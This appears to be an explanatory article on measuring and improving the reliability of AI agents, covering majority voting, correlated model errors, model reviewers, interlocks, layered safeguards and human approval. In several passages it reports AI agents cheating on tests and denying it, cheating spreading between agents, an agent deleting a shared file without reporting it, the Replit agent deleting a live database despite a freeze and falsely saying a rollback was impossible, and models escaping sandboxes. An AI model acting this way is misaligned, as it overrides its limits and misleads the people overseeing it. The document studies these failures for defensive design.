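An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards institute, found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, another test of hacking skills. That audit covered different models and used different methods, and NIST warns that its review of transcripts may have missed cases. Asking agents whether they cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

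The most current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

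| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be chance, but small differences may be. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. The average gives all 25 scenarios equal weight, so a company whose work offers more or fewer opportunities to cheat should expect a different rate. The rate also depends on the incentive. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that when agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work.

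Even the lowest of these rates is large for a company that wants failures to be rare. If an agent passes its automatic check in 99% of runs, including 0.8% of all runs in which it passes by cheating, the company would measure a failure rate of 1%, but the true rate would be 1.8%. If the agent passed by cheating in 4.1% of runs, the true rate would be 5.1%.

Retrying increases the chance of accepting a cheat. Suppose that on a difficult case an agent has a 30% chance of an honest success and a 5% chance of a cheat that passes the check. With one attempt, the chance of accepting a cheat is 5%. If the software keeps retrying until an attempt passes, the chance rises to 5/35, or about 14%. The software's pass@k looks excellent because almost every case eventually passes, but it counts the accepted cheats as successes.

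## Do extra copies, voters and reviewers multiply reliability?

Extra copies multiply reliability only when they fail independently. If three copies each fail on 1% of demands, independently of one another, a majority vote fails on about 0.03%. If every failure hits exactly two copies at once, the same vote fails on 1.5%. Separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and so do language models, so a company has to measure how much reliability a second or third copy adds.

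In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer from parts that occasionally fail. The machine carries each signal on several lines and repeatedly takes a majority among them, which removes errors before they accumulate. The parts that take the majority can fail too, so the output can never be more reliable than the last part that handles it. The method still works if failures are independent and rare enough. Error-correcting memory relies on a similar assumption, that one flipped bit is far more likely than three.

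### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose that a company runs three copies of its refund agent on every request and follows the majority. Each copy fails with probability *p*, and the vote fails if at least two copies do. There are three ways for exactly two copies to fail, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three fail with probability *p*³. If the failures are independent, the vote therefore fails with probability

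3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three copies fail independently on 1% of demands each, their majority vote fails on about 0.03%, a rate 34 times lower than that of one copy. Voting raises the failure rate if each copy is wrong more than half the time. If each copy fails on 60% of demands, the vote fails on 65%.

The gain looks even larger for components that are already good. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that each fail on one input in a million. If the programs fail independently, a vote among them fails on about three inputs in a trillion, so a system that runs once a second has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, they say, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

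Engineers often allow for common-cause failures with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that strike all the copies at once. If beta is 10% and each copy fails on 1% of demands, shared failures make a two-out-of-three vote fail on 0.1% of demands. Each copy also fails independently on 0.9% of demands, which adds about 3 × 0.009², or 0.024%. The total is about 0.12%, four times the 0.03% expected if all failures were independent. Adding more copies cannot help much, because the shared failures strike all of them.

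The beta-factor model assumes a particular pattern of shared failures, but a different pattern causes the most failed votes. If three copies each fail on 1% of demands, they produce 30 failures in 1,000 demands. A vote fails only when at least two copies fail together, so 30 failures can cause at most 15 failed votes, or 1.5%. This happens if copies A and B fail together on five demands, A and C on another five, and B and C on five more.

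| How the three copies fail (each on 1% of demands) | Failure rate of the vote |
|---|---|
| Never on the same demand | 0 |
| Independently | 0.0003 |
| 10% of failures shared by all three, the rest independent | 0.0012 |
| Always all together | 0.01 |
| Always in pairs | 0.015 |

All five rows look the same to someone who tests each copy separately.

Dependence between failures is much less of a problem in a chain, where every step has to succeed. If ten steps each succeed 99% of the time and fail independently, all ten succeed in 90.4% of runs. In the worst case, every failure spoils a different run, and 90% of runs succeed. If the steps always fail in the same runs, 99% succeed. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, prove that when two components tend to fail together, multiplying their success rates underestimates a chain's reliability, while multiplying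 their failure rates overestimates the protection from a backup. But the guaranteed worst-case minimum for a chain soon becomes useless as steps are added or become less reliable. It is zero for four steps that each succeed 75% of the time, and also for a hundred steps at 99%.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Identical copies of a program share all its design faults, so voting among them protects only against random faults. N-version programming is meant to address design faults too. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), researchers first proposed this in 1978, and people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap.

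The method depends on separate teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

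Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would have, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. The researchers rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Knight and Leveson's most persistent critic was Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, who was joined by several former students. The critics blamed the findings on a "casual programming process", student programmers and too little testing, and said that their own experiments had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than any for which the critics had published failure rates, and that the critics had counted faults without testing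 whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later examined 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. It also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

The critics more reasonably objected that Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if the wrong answers differed and none could win the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a program that must keep an aircraft flying, but less so where stopping is safe. Their original paper describes a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if the results differed. A refund system can likewise pass a case to a person when its copies disagree, so that only matching mistakes get through.

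The reply also reports that the average program failed on 0.0007 of inputs and the average group of three on 0.00004, so voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 18. If the programs had failed independently at that average rate, the vote would have failed on about 0.0000015 of inputs. Diversity was therefore well worth having in this experiment, but anyone relying on the formula would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 25.

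### Why separate teams fail together

Some of the faults behind these joint failures were in quite different parts of the programs but were triggered by the same inputs. Knight and Leveson had suspected that parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and when they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Eckhardt and Lee had expressed this idea mathematically in 1985. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two programs written separately then both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all the inputs in the operational profile gives

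P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures are independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than the first term alone would give.

Suppose that each program has an even chance of failing on the hardest 2% of requests and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of requests overall. Two programs fail together on 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% that independence would predict. A vote among three programs also has an even chance of failing on a hard request, so it fails on 1% of all requests, the same as a single program. This would be true even if the programmers had worked in complete isolation.

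Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods. Their version replaces the variance with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. If the requests that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two programs can fail together less often than if they failed independently. This is a good reason to use methods that differ in substance, such as reading a customer's letter and checking the delivery record, because two teams reading the same letter are likely to misread the same sentence.

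Butler and Finelli explain why testing cannot show whether versions of a very reliable program fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate was about 10⁻⁷.

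Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, regard diverse versions as a good way to achieve high reliability, and cite the long service records of some aircraft controls and railway signals. But they object to multiplying the versions' failure rates, because the system's true failure rate is often very much higher than the product.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

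Language models have more in common with each other than two teams of students do. Their developers train them on overlapping text, often by similar methods, and a company usually gives every copy of a model the same prompt.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Such agreement was more common between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

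These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, which matters because matching errors can win a vote. They do not measure how often both are wrong, so more accurate models may still be the better choice. Two models that each err on 1% of questions, always the same ones, are both wrong on 1%, while two models that each err on 20%, and whose errors are independent, are both wrong on 4%.

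Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% if the correlation is 0.2. The human figures come from other research, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Events that surprise everyone also contribute to the correlation, because they make all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

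Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether agents that share a model tend to fail together. In each of 18,000 trials, one agent did some work and handed it to a second, and ordinary code scored both. When both agents ran on the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one did. Each agent failed in about 39% of all trials, so if their failures had been independent, that figure would have been only about 24%. The second agent may sometimes have failed because it received poor work. But running it on a different model significantly weakened the link between the two agents' failures, so the shared model was probably part of the cause. Using a model from a different company did not weaken the link significantly further.

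A company can calculate a guaranteed minimum success rate for a chain of agents without assuming that the agents fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how often each agent succeeds, and how often each pair and each group of three all succeed on the same task. They then compute the lowest success rate for the whole chain that is consistent with these measurements, allowing for sampling error. For one chain of four agents, the guaranteed minimum was 25% when they used measurements of single agents and pairs, and 41% when they added the groups of three.

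The success rates of single agents and pairs don't determine how often three agents all succeed, and estimating this with a standard statistical model of dependence can get it wrong. In one example, three agents each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A common model puts the chance that all three succeed at 39%, but another pattern with the same single and pair rates gives 33%. If the second pattern is the true one, more data on single agents and pairs only makes an engineer who relies on the model more confident in the wrong figure.

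The guaranteed minimum holds only if the tasks are independent and drawn from the same distribution, but the agents need not be independent. It is mainly useful when the whole chain has never been run. A company that can run the whole chain should count how often it succeeds instead.

### Where voting has worked

The most striking success is MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without an error (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves.

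MAKER used a separate call to a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every vote on every move. Each call received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the software kept collecting answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right one wins with probability

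*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the model has practically no chance of completing a million moves correctly without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three, as the researchers did, raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need slightly more voting per step.

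The formula depends on independent errors, and the puzzle suited it unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no call required planning. The steps were tiny and nearly uniform, and the whole position fitted into a short prompt. Matching answers were identical, so ordinary code could compare them. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate in advance. In two separate runs on 10,000 sample steps, no step went wrong both times.

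Even so, some errors were correlated. Certain steps failed far more often than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The software reduced the problem by discarding very long or badly formatted answers, which often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. Meyerson and colleagues say the method requires the right answer to be likely and no wrong answer to be more likely. If a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, voting makes that mistake even more likely. For example, if the wrong answer has a 60% chance on each vote and a three-vote lead is needed to win, it wins 77% of the time.

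Unlike moving a disk, deciding whether a customer's complaint justifies a refund often has no single right answer that follows from a written rule, and a misleading policy could bias every vote in the same direction. A company could still separate out the mechanical parts of a case, such as finding the order number or adding up the prices, and use voting for those. For many of these steps, as for the puzzle, an ordinary program would be cheaper and more reliable.

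A smaller study, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), tested voting on a task closer to office work. Three different models read the official hazard codes of nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times per chemical. GPT-5 mini had no failures in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 7 in 87, and a small Qwen model had 30 in 90. Majority voting on each code corrected 36 of the 37 failures. The remaining failure came after a server error removed Gemini's vote, so the other two models had to agree.

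A company that had used GPT-5 mini alone would have had no failures, which is better than correcting 36 out of 37. Adding weaker voters can make the result less reliable than the best model's answer alone. If the other two models had failed independently at their measured rates, they would have outvoted GPT-5 mini on up to 2.7% of runs. They never failed on the same run, but this is only weak evidence of independence, because Gemini's failures all came from one chemical and Qwen's from three. All the failures occurred among the seven chemicals with more than one code. If each model's failing chemicals had been chosen at random from those seven, there would have been no overlap 57% of the time.

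Tunctürk and colleagues also allow for failures of the voter itself. If the voter fails on a share *v* of demands and too many models fail on a share *m*, the system fails on *v* + (1 − *v*)*m*. Adding models cannot bring this below *v*, and von Neumann made the same point about the last part in the machine. In their model, a voter that failed on 5% of demands would have cancelled most of voting's advantage over Gemini alone. Code that compares short hazard codes should fail much less often than that, but a language model that decides whether three long answers mean the same thing might not.

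### Cheating that spreads between agents

Copies can also fail together because one influences another. Agents on a team often read each other's work, so one agent's mistake can spread to the others even if they would have failed independently when working alone.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Vaid instructed them not to write code tailored to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

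A reviewer can reject nearly every cheat and still not prevent more cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it then cheated. They had seen in the record a way to pass a test that every correct solution failed. Removing rejected work from the record might stop this, but Vaid did not test it.

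Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could read the latest code from six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

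The habit carried over to new work more strongly when the agent still had the earlier conversation. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had been shown an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, versus 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A refund system that starts a new session for each case would avoid much of this carry-over, unless the agent can read a history of earlier cases that includes accepted mistakes.

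These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work, because honest agents could not pass the faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments still show that a failure rate measured on an agent working alone may not hold when it joins a team.

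### When does a model used as a reviewer add independent evidence?

A reviewer's approval is useful evidence if the reviewer rarely approves the first agent's actual mistakes. High accuracy on ordinary cases is much weaker evidence that the reviewer will catch those mistakes, because most ordinary cases are easy for both models.

Suppose an agent proposes a wrong refund on 1% of requests, and a second model reviews the proposals and approves 98% of the correct ones. If the reviewer also approves 10% of the wrong refunds, about 0.1% of the approved refunds are wrong, a tenfold improvement. If it approves 90% of the wrong ones, about 0.9% of the approved refunds are wrong, so the company pays for a second model that barely reduces the error rate.

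Kim and colleagues found this weakness when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

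Using a different model for the review is therefore a sensible start, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment supports it. But many of the same cases will still be hard for both models, so it probably helps more to give the reviewer different evidence. For example, a reviewer can detect that the agent opened the wrong order if it looks up the order itself before seeing the agent's conclusion, but not if it reads only the agent's summary. The reviewer can also have a narrower task than the agent, such as checking whether a delivery record contradicts the customer's claim. The result is easier to verify than a general opinion that the refund seems reasonable.

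Burns and Littlewood describe a case in which multiplying two probabilities is justified. A complex system with a known failure rate runs alongside a second system simple enough that it may have no faults, and either one can do the critical job alone. If the complex system fails once in 10,000 hours and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the simple one contains a fault, the pair fails at most once in ten million hours on average. Multiplying works because whether the simple system has a fault has no bearing on when the complex one will fail. The result is a maximum because the calculation assumes that a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does.

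A language model cannot be the simple system, because nobody could plausibly claim that it never fails. An action gate that blocks any refund larger than the original payment might qualify, but only with respect to that kind of mistake. The argument also holds only if the two systems do not share a wrong requirement. If the database records the wrong payment, the agent and the gate can both accept an excessive refund.

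If the reviewer is a model, the company has to measure how many of the agent's mistakes it misses. Planted mistakes take little work to produce but may be easier to spot than real ones. If the agent errs on 1% of requests, people have to check about 3,000 requests to find 30 real mistakes. If the reviewer catches all 30, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in ten, which would mean less than about one wrong refund in 1,000 requests. By the rule of three, the company could support the same limit by testing the agent and reviewer together on 3,000 requests and finding no approved mistakes, so measuring the reviewer separately saves no testing.

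## Which controls limit the harm when a component fails anyway?

The most dependable controls are outside the component and simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. They restrict what the component can do, take over when danger is near, or make the damage reversible. Engineers then need strong evidence mainly about the safeguard, which is much easier to get than strong evidence about a complex component.

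### Interlocks, watchdogs and safe states

An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. In an elevator, it stops the car from moving while the doors are open, whatever the control software commands. A payment system could block a refund until it has found a matching payment. A watchdog monitors a component from outside and intervenes when it detects a sign of trouble, such as the loss of a regular "heartbeat" signal. For an agent, the watchdog could be a short program that ends any run after 50 tool calls.

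These devices need a safe state, one the system can stay in without causing harm. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a car can usually stop somewhere safe. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its safe state might be circling at a safe height.

They also describe an F-16 flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to predict that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not work out what was wrong with the pilot.

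### How a simple controller takes over from a complex one

The F-16 system is an example of the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may be a person or a neural network, runs the system in normal operation. A decision module checks each command and, if necessary, hands control to a simple safety controller that engineers have verified. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

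Suppose that an experimental program drives a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and that braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

The decision module checks ten times a second. The car travels 2 metres between checks and needs 25 metres to stop. At 28 metres from the wall, the program can keep control, because the car will still be able to stop at the next check, 26 metres away. At 26 metres, the safety controller has to brake, because only 24 metres would be left at the next check, and the car stops one metre from the wall.

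At 24 metres the car would not have hit anything, but a crash would already be unavoidable. A checker therefore has to test whether the safety controller could still keep the system safe after the next command, because testing only whether a rule has already been broken would catch the problem too late.

The proof that the car will stop does not depend on how the driving program works, so engineers can replace the program without repeating the proof. This is an advantage over testing, where a new version of a component may invalidate the old results. The proof still depends on the brakes, the sensors and the braking rate, which would be lower on a wet road. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module themselves run correctly. *S3A* (2012) describes one remedy, which is to put them on a separate processor.

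A control can also do harm by intervening unnecessarily. The F-16 system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore made the system wait to intervene until an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

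A refund agent has a convenient safe state for most requests, in which the company keeps the money until a person reviews the case. Other agents may not have one. For example, stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records between two systems could leave both systems with incorrect records.

Checking the agent's actions is harder than finding a safe state. Software can use the laws of motion to calculate where a car will be in a tenth of a second, but it can't calculate whether a customer's parcel arrived damaged. A guarantee like the car's is therefore possible for a rule that ordinary code can check, such as a maximum refund, but not for the rule that every refund must be deserved.

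### Multiplying layers of protection

No single safeguard stops everything, so engineers use several. Chemical engineers estimate their combined effect with layers of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer fails to stop it, and compare the result with the frequency the company is willing to tolerate. LOPA became popular after a book about it appeared in 2001, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

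In this hypothetical example, an agent attempts a destructive action, such as deleting a customer database, ten times a year.

| Layer | Chance that it fails | Losses per year if the approver judges independently | Losses per year if the approver trusts the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 10 |
| Action gate | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Human approver | 1 in 10, or always | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Restoring a backup | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

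With an independent approver, the company would expect 10⁻⁴ unrecovered losses a year, or one in 10,000 years. If the approver assumes that anything the gate lets through must be safe, the rate is ten times higher. Testing the approver on requests that had not been through the gate would not reveal the higher rate.

The backup can depend on the other layers too. If the agent's account can delete both the database and the backups, one mistake can destroy both. With exposed backups and a trusting approver, the gate is the only layer left, and the company should expect a loss about every ten years.

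*LOPA and Human Reliability* counts a protection layer only if it is independent of the original fault and of the other layers, can stop the accident, is properly maintained, and has a validated failure rate. Some companies don't count human layers, partly because human error rates are hard to measure.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr says the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

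The freeze was only text for the model to read, and nothing outside the model enforced it. The same was true of Lemkin's instruction to wait for human approval, which the agent also ignored (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr's preview and live versions shared one database, which the agent could access directly during development. The company therefore had no effective gate or approver between the agent and the live data.

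The recovery layer worked but almost went unused. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, although Replit's introductory documentation described one, according to The Stack. Lemkin eventually recovered the data manually. A company should therefore test its recovery procedure before a failure and not rely on the failed component to determine whether the damage can be undone.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Agent sessions now connect to the development database, according to Replit's documentation. SaaStr believes this separation would have prevented the deletion. It was less convinced by a new planning-only mode, which lets users discuss changes safely but does not enforce a freeze.

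A developer may still publish faulty code that the agent wrote, which will then run on live data. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers can restore the live database to an earlier point in time, but on one plan the history goes back only seven days. Customers on that plan who discovered a deletion eight days after it happened would need their own backup.

### What each control stops in an agent

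For a refund agent, the main controls stop different failures:

| Control | A failure it stops | A failure that passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Deleting customer accounts, if the agent has no permission to delete | Refunding the wrong order |
| Action gate | A refund larger than the original payment | A permitted refund of the wrong amount |
| Transactions and rollback | An order left half-changed after a crash | An email already sent, or an error nobody notices |
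| Spending limit | Hundreds of wrong refunds in one day | Wrong refunds below the limit |
| Sandbox | Changes to files outside the agent's work area | Damage inside the work area |
| Abstention | A case that the agent marks as doubtful | A confident mistake |
| Human approval | An error that the approver notices | An error that looks routine |

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its job requires. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account (a login used by a program). This removes whole classes of failure with little downside. It can't prevent misuse of the access an agent needs, such as a refund agent's ability to issue refunds.

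An action gate can be stricter because it checks each proposed use of that access. However, a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies detailed invoices into a file and later sends the file to the auditor. A gate that checks only the last step allows the transfer, because the recipient is approved and the agent may send files.

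One gate keeps a record of where the contents of each file came from. Its developers tested it on two small, openly available models, each with 120 runs designed to cause violations and 120 ordinary runs. The gate reduced the number of runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6 for the first model and from 58 to 7 for the second. It also blocked some legitimate work, so completed ordinary tasks fell from 104 to 100 for the first model and from 110 to 106 for the second. Each check took about 24 milliseconds. When the records were incomplete, the gate blocked anything it could not assess, and the first model completed 77% of ordinary tasks instead of 83%. These were scripted tests, so the rates would probably differ in a company's own work.

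A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Longer workflows can use compensating actions, which reverse earlier steps one by one. *POLAR* (2026) proposes working out the recovery steps before an action and showing them to the person who approves the action. This would also reveal when no real recovery exists, such as when a company can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund but cannot force them to.

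Retrying after a rollback may repeat a systematic fault. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier point, but keeps information from the failed attempt so that the next attempt can differ.

Spending limits are crude, but they bound the loss without any estimate of the agent's failure rate. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and can refund up to $50 on each. A systematic fault could cost $50,000 a day. If legitimate refunds normally total about $900 a day, the company could set a daily limit of $2,000, and a fault that went unnoticed for three days would cost at most $6,000. On an unusually busy day, some customers would have to wait for their refunds.

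A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections that an agent can reach. It can also reduce the number of permission prompts, which fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to the company's *Beyond permission prompts*. But according to Anthropic's documentation, an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and an agent can damage project files it is allowed to change. Sandboxes also fail. In the summer of 2026, several AI laboratories reported that models had reached systems outside their test environments, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

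Abstention is useful only if the agent recognises that it should stop. Hochstein (2026) predicts in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents responding to computer outages will sometimes make them worse through repeated repairs before a person gets involved. A simple safeguard is ordinary code that limits the number of repair attempts and then calls someone.

### How often do people catch an agent's mistakes?

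People often approve an agent's mistakes, particularly after answering many prompts. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic also tested 1,053 people by including a dangerous command among their prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) blocked it, Hyrax reports. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

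An approver with that record would miss 86% of destructive actions. At that rate, the illustrative calculation gives about 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ losses a year, nearly as many as with an approver who always trusts the gate.

People approve fewer unsafe requests when the approval prompt gives them more information. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps reduced this to 33%. A display that also explained the combined effect of those steps reduced it to 24%, although this further drop could be due to chance. The fullest display doubled the median decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds, and people approved 86% of legitimate requests instead of 92%. Real approvers see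 far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did and may be less alert.

People do not necessarily look harder at the cases an automatic check leaves for them. In Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised a simulated agent, and seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. When a model handled the routine actions and passed on the rest, people approved 46%. The difference is small, but it does not support the assumption that fewer prompts lead to closer scrutiny.

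In Yan's study, another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When the software then asked them about excessive actions, they approved 67% of them. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight. But 59% of those asked about permanently deleting an old work file approved it, compared with 35% of the people who reviewed every action. A "never" rule would have blocked the deletion without relying on anyone's attention.

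Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, a model that assesses each action and blocks those it identifies as dangerous. It stopped 89% of the commands in the company's test, far more than the human testers did. Anthropic also says that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopted it may differ from those that did not. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that the classifier missed 17% of real cases in which an agent exceeded its task and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic does not consider it a replacement for careful human review of critical systems.

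Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions include 100 dangerous ones. The classifier catches 83 of these but also raises about 4,000 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms are false. A person who has to review every alarm will soon learn to expect false ones.

Many users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompts did not make the effect of the action clear.

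A more practical design requires human review only for actions that are both serious and hard to reverse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Reviewing all 1,000 of a refund agent's daily requests at 33 seconds each would take more than nine hours, while reviewing only the 50 largest refunds would take about 28 minutes. The spending limit would cap losses on the others.

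## What is a failure rate worth when an attacker chooses the input?

A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs is of very little use against an attacker, who searches for inputs that fail and then reuses them. Suppose a refund agent has handled 300,000 ordinary test requests without an error, which supports a limit of one failure in 100,000. A customer then finds a wording that produces an undeserved refund nine times out of ten and posts it on a forum. If 200 people copy it, the company pays about 180 wrong refunds, even though the limit still holds for requests like those in the test.

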